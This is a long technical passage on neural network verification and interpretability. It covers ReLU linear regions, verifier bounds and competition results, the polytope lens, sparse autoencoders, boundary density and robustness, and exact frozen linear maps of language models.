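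A unit whose sum cannot change sign within the box is called stable, and it needs no on/off variable because it acts as an affine function there. Most of the difficulty comes from the remaining units, because k of them can have up to 2^k on/off patterns. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ in how hard they are to verify. For example, the Relusplitter test problems use networks rewritten so that stable units become unstable while the outputs stay the same.

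### Why there is no fast method for every network

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems built in the same way.

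Let the inputs xA, xB and xC be 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause fails only if B is true and the other two are false, so the unit ReLU(xB - xA - xC) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. An output that subtracts all such units from 1 reaches 1 only if every clause holds. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, we add a second output that sums ReLU(x) - ReLU(2x - 1) over all inputs x, and require it to be at most zero. Each term in this sum is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. With v variables and c clauses, the network has a single hidden layer of c + 2v units.

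A method that quickly answered every question about such networks would also quickly solve every formula of this kind, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. But the problem is no harder than solving these formulas, because if the class can change, it does so under some activation pattern, and linear programming can quickly check any proposed pattern. As with counting regions, the theorem concerns only the worst case.

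### Bracketing units between lines

Verifiers can often avoid most of the on/off choices by replacing the exact ReLU with two lines that enclose it. If a unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, ReLU is never above the line u·(z - l)/(u - l), which joins its end points, and never below the line α·z, for any slope α between 0 and 1. Verifiers can combine these lines layer by layer into an affine lower bound on the network's output. The minimum of that bound over a box of inputs is easy to compute.

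The limit is valid but may be too low to be useful. In the example, the upper line for h2 is 0.25·(x1 - x2) + 0.075, so at x1 = x2 it is 0.075 above the true value of zero. Different methods guarantee the following lower limits on y:

| Method | Guaranteed lower limit on y |
|---|---|
| Separate range for each unit | 0.2 |
| Lines, with α = 1 for h1 | 0.15 |
| Lines, with α = 0 for h1 | 0.2 |
| Lines, with the best α for h1 (0.375) | 0.275 |
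| Lines, after splitting the box where h2 switches | 0.4 |
| Exact minimum | 0.4 |

The class changes at 0.3, so even the best lines cannot answer the question, but splitting on h2 does. Where x1 is at most x2, h2 is zero and y is at least 0.5. Where x1 is larger, both coordinates are at least 0.5, so h1 is also stable and the formula p1 is exact. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 competitions, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent and splits only where the limits are too loose. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, adds a step that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the input range. According to the α,β-CROWN team, this can more than halve the running time for proofs that a network keeps a controlled system stable.

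The same approach works for smooth activations, because SiLU and GELU also fit between two lines on any bounded interval. Because these lines bound the original function, a proof based on them holds for the original network, which isn't guaranteed if the activation is replaced with a piecewise linear copy. Unlike with ReLU, splitting the interval never makes the bounds exact, but it can make them as tight as necessary.

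Attention also requires brackets for products. If g is at least g1 and v is at least v1, then (g - g1)·(v - v1) cannot be negative, so

g·v ≥ g1·v + v1·g - g1·v1

The right-hand side is affine in g and v and is less than the product by exactly (g - g1)·(v - v1). This gap is large when both ranges are wide. The softmax also needs upper and lower bounds, and the looseness of the bounds accumulates from layer to layer.

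### What verifiers could settle in 2026

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks varied enormously in size, as these examples show:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
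| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

The total mostly reflects performance on small networks, since almost a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some questions about VGG-16 allow changes to only one pixel and others allow changes to all of them. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and are thousands of times smaller than even a small language model. Their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation to make verification easier.

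Verification also takes a lot of computation for networks trained to make it easier. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such image classifiers, each with 10,000 test images. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier α,β-CROWN reached no answer in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases. The worst network classified 85.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the verifier could prove its answer both correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel for only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3%.

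Splitting matters for these results. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, partly because it entered only 17 of the benchmarks.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Many methods reason about exact real numbers, but computers round, so an answer very close to a class boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of producing proofs that a separate program can check.

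A local map shows which parts of the input are responsible for the class. Even a reliable proof that no input in the box changes the class does not show this, but a verifier can find those parts through a series of queries.

### Features that provably fix the class

A set of input features is sufficient for a prediction if keeping them at their current values guarantees the same class, whatever values the other features take within an allowed range. An algorithm can find such a set in a single pass through the features. It starts with every feature fixed, then frees them one at a time, using a verifier to check whether the class can now change. If it can, the algorithm fixes that feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free. The features still fixed at the end are a sufficient set, and freeing any one of them would lose the guarantee.

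Suppose the two-unit network now assigns class A whenever y is positive, both inputs may range from 0 to 2, and the current input is (0.1, 1.5). If we let x1 vary first, y stays at or above 1.5, so x2 = 1.5 is enough to guarantee the class. If we let x2 vary first, y stays at or above 0.2, so x1 = 0.1 is also enough by itself. Both explanations are proved, and the search order determines which one we get. Gradient times input assigns only 0.2 to x1 and 3.0 to x2, which doesn't show that x1 alone is enough.

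The search finds a set from which no feature can be removed, but another set may be smaller. Finding the smallest one is harder than verification, because the method has to search over sets as well as over the values of the free features. Even the simple search takes 784 questions for a 784-pixel image, or nearly 22 hours if each takes 100 seconds. The questions get harder as the search continues, because freeing more features widens the ranges of the units' sums and leaves fewer units stable. If the verifier runs out of time on a question, the method can keep that feature fixed. The final set is still sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

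The set of fixed features depends on the range allowed for the other features as well as on the network. If released pixels can take any value, the allowed inputs include images of random noise that no camera would produce, and a feature may stay in the set only because of them. A narrower range gives smaller sets, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers fewer inputs.

### The cost of exact Shapley values

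Shapley values divide the change in output between a baseline and the current input. Imagine switching the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their current values. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output when it switches, taken over all possible orders. With the baseline (0, 0), the two-unit network gives:

| | At (1.5, 1.4) | At (1.4, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of x1 and x2 | -0.4 and 3.9 | -0.3 and 4.1 |
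| Gradient times input for x1 and x2 | -1.5 and 7.0 | 2.8 and 3.0 |

The Shapley values hardly change across the boundary x1 = x2, because they depend only on outputs, which are continuous, and not on slopes. But computing them requires the output at every mixture of baseline and current values, and the number of mixtures grows from four for two inputs to 2^n for n inputs.

Piecewise linearity gives no general shortcut for computing exact Shapley values. To show this, we apply ReLU to the first output of the clause network above. On inputs of 0 and 1, the result g is 1 if the formula holds and 0 otherwise. We then add an input t and make the new output ReLU(g + t - 1), which equals g when t is 1 and zero when t is 0. With a baseline of all zeros and a current input of all ones, the Shapley value of t is an average of g over every combination of true and false values, with positive weights.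 It is therefore above zero exactly when some combination satisfies the formula. A fast method for computing exact Shapley values of ReLU networks would thus also determine quickly whether a formula can be satisfied, as a fast verifier would.

Shapley values are easy to compute if all the mixtures lie in a single linear region, because each value is then the slope times the input's change from the baseline. Otherwise, people usually estimate the values from a random sample of orders to limit the computation.

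### Short descriptions with a proven error

Verification can also support an explanation that is short and only approximately correct. Kaulen and colleagues describe test problems based on a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Researchers first approximated the controller with a set of affine formulas, each for its own region of the input space. A verifier then has to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula throughout the region:

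Ax + b - margin ≤ output ≤ Ax + b + margin

This description, unlike the exact list of regions, can be as short as its author wants if a wider margin is acceptable. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the surroundings. With so few inputs, a person can understand what each formula means and a verifier can split the input range finely.

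## Are linear regions meaningful units for understanding a network?

Proofs and lists of regions describe what a network outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also want to know what its internal states represent. For that they need units, which are parts of the network's state that they can label, such as "dog's nose" or "decimal point", and follow from layer to layer. Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as these units in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), and tested the idea on the image classifier InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and on GPT-2 Small.

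### Problems with neurons and directions

The most obvious unit is the single neuron. Some neurons respond to one kind of thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Black and colleagues show a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responds to dogs' noses and to metal poles. A neuron in GPT-2 Medium responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions.

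Many researchers therefore prefer directions to regions as units of explanation. A layer with n units turns each input into a vector of n activations, and a direction in that space is a weighted combination of the units. On this view, the vector's direction encodes what is present and its length encodes how strongly. But at most n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions. If a layer represents more than n features, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap, so an input with one feature also registers weakly on others. A list of directions leaves out the ReLU, which Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 removes much of this interference by setting a unit's output to zero when its summed input stays below the threshold.

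Directions also fail to keep their effect when we change the length of the vector. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah. The two-unit network from the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose its inputs x1 and x2 are activations of an earlier layer, and the network chooses class A if y is positive and class B if it is negative. We follow the direction (1, 0.4):

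| Activations | Units on | Output y | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.08) | h2 only | 0.14 | A |
| (1, 0.4) | h1 and h2 | -0.5 | B |
| (2, 0.8) | h1 and h2 | 0.5 | A |

The class changes twice although the direction stays the same, so anyone who labels this direction "B" also has to say over what range of lengths the label applies. The simple version of the directions view does not provide that range, and Black and colleagues hoped that polytopes would.

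### Activation patterns as codes

Inside a polytope the local map is fixed, so moving a given distance in a given direction always changes the output by the same amount. A single polytope is too small and too specific to be a useful unit. But neighbouring polytopes often have similar maps, and Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of these neighbours.

They identify each polytope by its activation pattern, written as a string of ones and zeros called a spline code, after the max-affine spline operators of the second section. A code can start at any layer and end at any later one. It identifies a polytope in the space of activations entering the first of these layers and records the path those activations take through the units. Each feedforward layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 units, so a code for three of these layers has 9,216 digits.

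The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of digits in which they differ. The codes of neighbouring polytopes normally differ in one digit. Black and colleagues expect a small Hamming distance to mean a small difference between local maps, if no weights are unusually large. This holds on average in the two-unit network. The local matrices for the codes 11, 10, 01 and 00 are (-1, 5), (2, 2), (-3, 3) and (0, 0). The length of the difference between two matrices averages 3.5 when their codes differ in one digit and is 5.1 when they differ in both.

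Hamming distance can also fail badly as a proxy. In the version of this network with four hidden units, also from the first section, two units switch together where the function has no crease. The codes on either side differ in two digits, but the local map is exactly the same. Hamming distance counts the units whose states differ, so it reveals little about how the function changes if the effects of many of those differences cancel.

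The codes are even less informative for GPT-2, because GELU and attention are not piecewise linear. A code still records the signs of the units' sums, but inputs with the same code need not share a map. Black and colleagues suggest soft codes as a possible way to handle GELU, but leave open how to handle attention, which multiplies activations from different tokens.

### Do similar codes share a meaning?

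Black and colleagues predicted that a polysemantic direction would pass through several groups of polytopes, each group with a single meaning. To find such groups, they used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters of points. They first clustered activation vectors, and most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA letters or an emotional state.

Clustering GPT-2's codes by Hamming distance also revealed themes. A cluster in an early layer groups "http" with "https". Clusters in later layers contain terms for groups of patients in medical trials, references to figures and tables, or decimal points in numbers. This is mildly surprising because a code discards the size of every activation. But each digit represents an inequality that the activations satisfy, and thousands of inequalities together confine them to a small part of the space.

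People wrote these labels after reading examples, and some are tentative. Black and colleagues describe one cluster as "words followed by commas (or conjunctive pronouns?)". A more serious problem is that the clusters do not test what is distinctive about the proposal. A commenter on the Alignment Forum distinguished two claims. The first is that a network gives similar examples similar activation vectors. The second is that the positions of examples along one polysemantic direction fall into several meaningful groups. Only the second would be strong evidence for polytopes. Sharkey replied that they had clustered whole vectors, using all 3,072 units at six tokens per text for GPT-2 and all channels at one fixed position per image for InceptionV1. The clusters therefore support only the first claim, which people who hold the directions view also accept.

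A further experiment came closer to testing the second claim, and its result favours directions. Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few fixed directions with weights that are never negative. They extracted 64 directions from the fourth layer of GPT-2 Small and checked which code clusters contained the examples most closely aligned with each direction. The directions mostly had a single meaning. If they had mixed meanings, their examples should have come from several unrelated clusters. The same procedure gave similar results in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues conclude that both models use directions to some extent, and that some directions keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer.

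This check is also limited because the plots show only the examples with the highest alignment and leave out the smallest clusters. A direction may look simpler at its extreme than it is elsewhere. Black and colleagues mention that Bolukbasi and colleagues, in a 2021 paper on the language model BERT, warned that top examples can suggest one simple concept where the network encodes something more complex.

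### Are there more boundaries between classes?

If a network uses its nonlinearities to distinguish classes, region boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues tested this on pairs of images in InceptionV1. Because images of different classes also tend to lie further apart, the researchers divided the Hamming distance between each pair's codes by the Euclidean distance between its activation vectors.

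Same-class pairs had a lower density, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (t(1873.3) = -14.7, p = 3.8 × 10^-46). But a large sample can produce a large t even when the difference is small, and Black and colleagues call this difference small. If each group had about 1,000 pairs and the distributions were bell-shaped, a t of this size would mean that a random same-class pair has a lower density than a random different-class pair only about two-thirds of the time. A boundary count would then be a poor guide to whether two particular images belong to the same class.

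The difference grows towards the output. This makes sense because early layers respond to lines and curves, which two photographs of dogs may not share, whereas later layers respond to fur and faces. The difference is absent in an untrained network, which suggests that it comes from training. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, though, because the untrained network's activations converge on the same output whatever the input, as Black and colleagues noticed in their scaling experiments. Batch normalisation may be the cause.

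### Scaling activations again

Black and colleagues' remaining prediction was that boundaries mark the range of lengths over which a direction keeps its meaning. If so, scaling an activation vector up or down should change the predicted class where the vector crosses many boundaries. They found a dense shell of boundaries around the origin, which the vector crossed at about half its original length. The shell appeared even in directions of random noise, though not in the untrained network. Beyond the original length, the boundaries became less dense, yet the class still changed many times. They conclude that boundaries mark only the inner end of the range.

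The table for the two-unit network shows that the class doesn't have to change at a polytope boundary. Along the direction (1, 0.4), h1 switches on at 0.71 times that vector, but the class changes at 0.28 and 1.5 times the vector, where no unit switches. Inside a polytope, the output along a fixed direction is a slope times the length plus a constant, so it can change sign while the map stays the same. In a classifier with many classes, one class's score can overtake another's inside a polytope for the same reason.

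Changes of class inside a single polytope are common at large scales because scaling an activation vector moves it along a ray from the origin. Each unit in the next layer computes the sum s·(w·a) + b, where s is the scale, a is the activation vector, w holds the unit's weights and b is its bias. That sum crosses zero at most once as s grows. Units in later layers may switch more often, but only finitely many times. After the last switch, every class score is a straight-line function of s, and any further change of class happens inside one polytope. So even if we knew every boundary, we would still need the affine function in each polytope to know where a direction changes its effect.

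### Correct mathematics and useful units

Every ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its inputs into polytopes. A commenter pointed this out when Black and colleagues published their proposal on the Alignment Forum in September 2022. The existence of polytopes therefore cannot show that they are the right units for understanding a trained network. The comparisons with the untrained network partly answer this objection, because they show that training rearranges the boundaries, but they do not show that the new arrangement is easier to understand through polytopes than through directions.

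The commenter also rejected the idea that the directions view treats the network as linear. A researcher can look for meaningful directions before and after a nonlinear layer and regard the layer as the computation that turns one set into the other. He cited his own analysis of a network that performs modular addition, in which the explanation consists of such steps. If this is the directions view, it must explain polysemantic neurons and effects of scale, but they do not refute it.

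Black and colleagues aimed their criticism at a "naive" version of the view and presented polytopes as a modification of it. They also argue that even with a good list of directions, the nonlinear step would still be hard to predict. When several overlapping features are active at once, their interference determines which units turn on. Each combination can produce a different pattern, so someone reasoning about the network without running it would have to work out the interference every time. They concede that this difficulty disappears if interference is negligible on the inputs that actually occur. The experiments on clusters and boundaries did not measure how much interference real networks have.

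#### Normalisation

A more specific objection is that transformers rescale the whole vector in a normalisation step before each layer, which could move it into a different polytope. If a feature's meaning depended on the polytope, this could change the meaning. The change would be hard to control because the rescaling factor depends on every feature present, so training might produce networks in which directions carry the meaning instead.

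Sharkey agreed that this was reasonable and said the group had not thought much about it. He added that meaningful polytopes and meaningful directions can coexist. If all boundaries pass through the origin, as they do in a ReLU network without biases, each polytope is a cone, and scaling a vector keeps it in its cone. But each layer would still be nonlinear, so an explanation would have to account for the changes between cones.

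A later post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, turned the objection into an argument for directions. Normalisation gives v and 3v the same result, so the feedforward layer cannot respond differently to the two lengths. This argument is valid when the vector consists of only one feature. If a second feature u is present, tripling v changes the mixture from u + v to u + 3v. Normalisation preserves that change in proportions, so different units may turn on. Researchers would again need to measure whether other features usually cancel out in practice, for example by gradually rotating a normalised vector towards a direction and watching how smoothly the layer's output changes.

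#### Breaking a region into features

The hardest problem for polytopes is decomposing an input into its features. A photograph of a duck on a sunny day has at least two features, and an explanation should be able to treat them separately. But a cluster of similar codes may correspond to "duck on a sunny day" as a whole, without separating the duck from the weather.

Labelling every combination of features soon becomes impossible. With 1,000 features, of which three are active at a time, there are about 166 million combinations, and each might need its own cluster. A set of directions needs only 1,000 labels, one for each feature. Black and colleagues acknowledge that polytopes do not yet let anyone understand a network through features that make sense independently. They were not sure whether the gains justified giving up directions that are valid everywhere.

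Sharkey suggested looking for directions in the space of codes. Each direction would correspond to a set of units that tend to switch together, perhaps across several layers, and one could try to describe an input's route as a sum of these sets. He expected the sets to interact, so adding them would not always work, and he did not know how to solve this problem.

### Dictionaries of directions

Much of the later work took the other route and searched for better directions. A sparse dictionary method approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list that is longer than the vector itself. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reproduce activations. For an activation vector a it computes

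z = ReLU(W_e a + b_e)

and then reconstructs a as W_d z + b_d. The columns of W_d are the dictionary's directions, and the entries of z are the amounts of each. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the sum of the entries of z, which drives most of them to zero.

Black and colleagues had already noted that clustering is the extreme case of a sparse dictionary where only one entry can be active at a time. Allowing several active entries solves the problem of the duck in the sun, provided that the network combines features by adding them. Sharkey worked on sparse coding, and in a forum discussion he considered applying it to both feedforward activations and the vectors that a transformer passes between its layers.

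A sparse autoencoder with ReLU is itself a piecewise linear network, and its activation pattern is the set of active dictionary entries. Training encourages this pattern to be sparse, with a few ones among thousands of zeros, so it is a much better candidate for a readable code than the original network's pattern. However, it describes what is present in one layer, not how the next layer will transform it. Transcoders, covered in the next section, try to describe that transformation.

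Neither sparsity nor addition guarantees that a dictionary matches the network's own computation. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues, against a common claim, that the running sum of layer outputs in a transformer is not linear with respect to anything that helps researchers much. Adding a direction to this sum does seem to change a model's behaviour consistently in some cases, but this is an empirical regularity that does not follow from layers adding their outputs.

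Sharkey later moved on from activations. In episode 41 of AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, he recalls noticing conceptual and practical problems with a popular approach and describes an alternative that breaks up a network's parameters instead. The formula for the local matrix in the first section, W_L D_(L-1) ... D_1 W_1, gives one reason to find this attractive. Only the on/off matrices D change from region to region. The weight matrices stay the same, so a part of the weights with a clear role would belong to every region.

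### Boundaries as a measure of curvature

Other researchers still use polytopes but no longer try to interpret them individually. *On polytopes*, a later forum post, argues that the shapes of individual polytopes are mostly noise. Suppose we approximate a sine curve by choosing random points on it and joining them with straight lines. The lengths of the segments depend on which points we chose, so studying them wouldn't teach us much about the sine function.

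The density of segments can still be informative. Where a curve's second derivative is four times as large, segments must be half as wide to keep the same error, so a good approximation has twice as many there. The post concludes that boundary density is a rough measure of how sharply the network's function curves, and predicts that better measures of curvature will replace it.

This offers a simpler reading of the result on image pairs. A classifier's scores have to change between classes but can stay fairly level within one, so we should expect more bends between classes whatever the units of meaning are. The same reading applies to a 2024 finding by Humayun and colleagues, described in the post, that region boundaries gather around the training examples early in training and around the borders between classes later. The post compares this to small magnets on a rubber sheet above a larger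 magnet, where each small magnet first makes its own dent and then whole areas settle into flat plateaus with bends at their edges.

*On polytopes* also discusses a method, from an overlapping group of researchers, that uses statistics about the signs of a Llama model's units to separate toxic from non-toxic text. These aggregate statistics can help classify a text without identifying any part of the model that represents toxicity. The post's rejection of tropical geometry, a related area of mathematics, is more contestable. In the discussion of the post, one reader called it overconfident, arguing that only sustained work by an expert could settle the matter.

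Measurements of region shapes support the objection that linear regions are noise. In their comparison of seven training methods, Muthivhi and van Zyl also measured the average number of sides per region. The average was between 3.52 and 3.57 for every method on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, although the methods differed widely in accuracy. This average presumably reflects how lines divide a plane rather than what the network has learned.

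Muthivhi and van Zyl associate elongated regions with inputs that lie near a boundary, and measure elongation on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the seven methods, BYOL had the most elongated regions on MNIST and the least elongated on FashionMNIST. The measure is also doubtful, because it compares the width and height of a box around each region. A thin diagonal sliver can have a square box and so score 0, the same as a circle. Muthivhi and van Zyl do report that region measurements give early warning of representation collapse, a failure in which an encoder gives nearly all images the same features. The whole function becomes flat during collapse, and an aggregate measure should detect that kind of change.

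### Boundaries and robustness

Boundaries near an input matter for robustness even if they don't correspond to differences in meaning. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) measure these boundaries with local complexity in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They place a small frame of points around an input, pass it through the network, and count the units whose sums are positive at some of the points and negative at others. For the two-unit network at (1.5, 1.4), a frame extending 0.2 along each axis gives a count of 1 because it crosses h2's boundary but not h1's.

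Fahradyan and colleagues report that Humayun and colleagues found this count first falls during training, then rises and falls again. Networks became more resistant to adversarial attacks during the second fall, long after their accuracy on ordinary test data had levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the second fall to massive activations, a few values in a network's hidden vectors that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

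A unit with weights (0.5, 1), no bias and incoming activations (1, -0.6) has a weighted sum of -0.1, and its boundary is 0.09 away. If the first activation grows to 100, the sum becomes 49.4 and the distance 44. The unit now stays on for any ordinary change in the second activation, and the layer behaves more like a single affine map around the data. Fahradyan and colleagues prove a version of this for whole ReLU networks, assuming that the massive activation dominates the vector at every layer and that the other weights do not cancel its effect.

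To test the causal claim, they set the largest activations to zero in three transformers, and compared this with zeroing the same number of random activations. Each cell below gives the original value, the value without the largest activations, and the value without random ones:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Predictions unchanged by an attack (%) | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | 71.9 / 59.4 / 71.7 | 39.8 / 21.9 / 38.8 | 47.6 / 62.0 / 47.2 |
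| GPT | 63.5 / 26.0 / 63.7 | 59.4 / 2.0 / 57.3 | 11.7 / 43.1 / 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | 41.2 / 21.1 / 40.6 | 6.6 / 1.0 / 6.1 | 2,483 / 3,256 / 2,518 |

Removing the massive activations brings boundaries closer to the data and makes predictions easier to change, as the theory implies. But it also severely reduces accuracy, so the loss of robustness may come from damaging the model in some other way. Zeroing random activations is a weak control, because most activations are small and zeroing them hardly changes the vector. The attacks on the two language models also move token embeddings by small amounts, which editing the text cannot do.

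These activations typically have nearly the same value for every input, and they often occur at the first token, a full stop or a line break. Fahradyan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues in which replacing them with their average value barely changed performance. This matters for the polytope lens because it suggests that a network can move its boundaries away from its data by adding a large constant that carries no information about the input.

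## What do exact linear maps of a language model on one input show?

A language model with softmax attention and normalisation has no linear regions, but we can still write its output on one chosen input as an exact matrix product. Each nonlinear step multiplies a linear term by a factor that also depends on the input, such as an attention weight, a normalisation factor or a gate. If we freeze these factors at their values on the chosen input, only linear steps remain, and together they form a frozen linear map.

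### Freezing attention, normalisation and gates

The simplest case is the two-token attention head from the fourth section, whose tokens are two numbers, a and b. At (2, 1) and a temperature of 1, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.88·2 + 0.12·1 = 1.88. Freezing the weights at these values gives the linear map 0.88·a + 0.12·b, which matches the head's output at (2, 1) by construction.

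The map is no longer exact when the inputs change. If b rises from 1 to 1.5, the frozen map gives 1.94, but the head's output falls from 1.88 to 1.87 because attention shifts towards the smaller number. The head's true slopes at (2, 1) are 1.20 and -0.09. They correctly predict the effect of small changes, but multiplying each by its input and adding the results gives 2.30, not the head's output of 1.88. By contrast, in a ReLU network without biases, the same matrix gives both the output and the slopes.

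Ignoring biases, a full attention layer computes w_i1 W_V x_1 + ... + w_iN W_V x_N for token i. If the attention weights w_ij are frozen, the layer multiplies token j's vector by the fixed matrix w_ij W_V.

In RMSNorm, freezing the root mean square r(x) of a vector x leaves a division by a constant. The true derivative of x/r(x) is

(I - x xᵀ/|x|²)/r(x)

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this derivative by x gives zero, because doubling x leaves the normalised vector unchanged if we ignore the tiny constant in the denominator. Gradient times input therefore assigns a total of zero to a normalisation step whose output is not zero.

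In a SwiGLU layer, we can freeze the factor SiLU(Wx) at its value for the given input and write its entries on the diagonal of a matrix D. The product of this factor and Vx then becomes DVx, which is linear in x. A plain SiLU unit computes z·σ(z), so we freeze σ(z) instead. Residual connections and the remaining matrices are already linear. Any biases add an offset, as in a ReLU network, but many open-weight language models have no biases.

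### One matrix per token

James Golden applies this procedure to whole models in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*. For a prompt with token vectors x_0, ..., x_k, the final vector y, from which the model computes its next-token scores, is

y = J_0 x_0 + J_1 x_1 + ... + J_k x_k

Each matrix J_i depends on the entire prompt but multiplies only its own token's vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian, after the software instruction "detach", which treats a value as a constant when computing derivatives. The method needs no training and takes about ten seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B.

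Golden tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, and found relative errors below 10^-13 in 64-bit arithmetic. An earlier version, Golden (2025), *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, reports errors of about 10^-6 in 32-bit and 10^-3 in 16-bit arithmetic, and also covers a compressed copy of Llama 3.3 70B. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, as we should expect if the two sides differ only by rounding. The ordinary Jacobian does not come close to reproducing the output.

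Golden then analyses the matrices with a singular value decomposition. This splits a matrix into terms that each map one input direction to one output direction, with a strength called the singular value. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, and it is close to 1 if a single term dominates. For example, singular values of 10 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.01. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

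Many of the strongest directions decode to related words. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and the strongest output directions decode to "most" and "first". The input directions decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and some words with no clear connection to the prompt. In Qwen 3 14B, words about bridges and roads are readable from about layer 25. One of the weaker directions in the later layers decodes to "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Elvis".

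Golden states that the map is accurate only at the input it was computed for and would be extremely different a short distance away. He calls the model "pointwise" linear, not piecewise linear, and the paper's final title no longer contains the word "locally". He adds that accuracy near the input matters less for language models, because their inputs are always whole tokens. But people also use explanations to predict what would happen if a word were different. The frozen map cannot be used to predict this, because changing a word can change every matrix in the sum.

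### Many maps reproduce the same output

Exact reconstruction is weak evidence about how a model works, because a matrix that ignores the model's workings can achieve it too. For any function f and any nonzero input x, the matrix

f(x) xᵀ/|x|²

turns x into f(x), because xᵀx equals |x|². We can write it down from the input and output alone. For a vector with 3,072 entries, the requirement Jx = y gives 3,072 equations for 9.4 million unknowns, so countless other matrices also satisfy it. The local map of a ReLU network has no such freedom, because one matrix and one offset have to fit every input in a region.

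This trivial matrix also has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its only input direction is x, which decodes to the input token, and its only output direction is f(x), which decodes to the model's prediction. If we build the same kind of matrix for each layer's output, its output direction decodes to whatever that layer's vector decodes to, so readable words also emerge in the later layers. Golden's main findings about the strongest direction therefore do not show that the frozen map captures the computation. The weaker directions could show more, since the trivial matrix has none, but they are harder to interpret.

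Golden offers a steering experiment as further validation. He computes the frozen map of an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", applies it to the token vectors of a new prompt, and mixes the result into that layer's output. Qwen 3 8B then continues "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. But the trivial matrix for "The Golden Gate" turns every new input into a multiple of the same vector, so using it would amount to adding an ordinary steering vector. Steering could therefore have worked in the three pilot examples even with a map that contains no information about the mechanism.

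The choice of what to freeze matters as well. Consider a single gated unit that computes SiLU(x1)·x2. At (2, 1) its output is 1.76. The table compares four linear maps that reproduce this output with the true slopes:

| Map | Coefficients of x1 and x2 | Shares of x1 and x2 | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze SiLU(x1) | 0 and 1.76 | 0 and 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Freeze σ(x1)·x2 | 0.88 and 0 | 1.76 and 0 | 1.76 |
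| Average of these two maps | 0.44 and 0.88 | 0.88 and 0.88 | 1.76 |
| Trivial matrix | 0.70 and 0.35 | 1.41 and 0.35 | 1.76 |
| True slopes | 1.09 and 1.76 | 2.18 and 1.76 | 3.94 |

We attribute either none or all of the output to x1, depending on which factor we freeze. Setting either input to zero makes the output zero, so both are necessary. We found this by changing the inputs, and could not have found it by comparing reconstruction errors.

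### Relevance propagation uses the same device

When we apply layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from the fifth section, to a transformer, products and normalisation make it hard to keep the total relevance constant across layers. If we freeze the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates, every step becomes a weighted sum, and the simplest form of LRP reduces to gradient times input on the frozen model. The inputs' relevance scores then add up to the output, apart from any bias terms.

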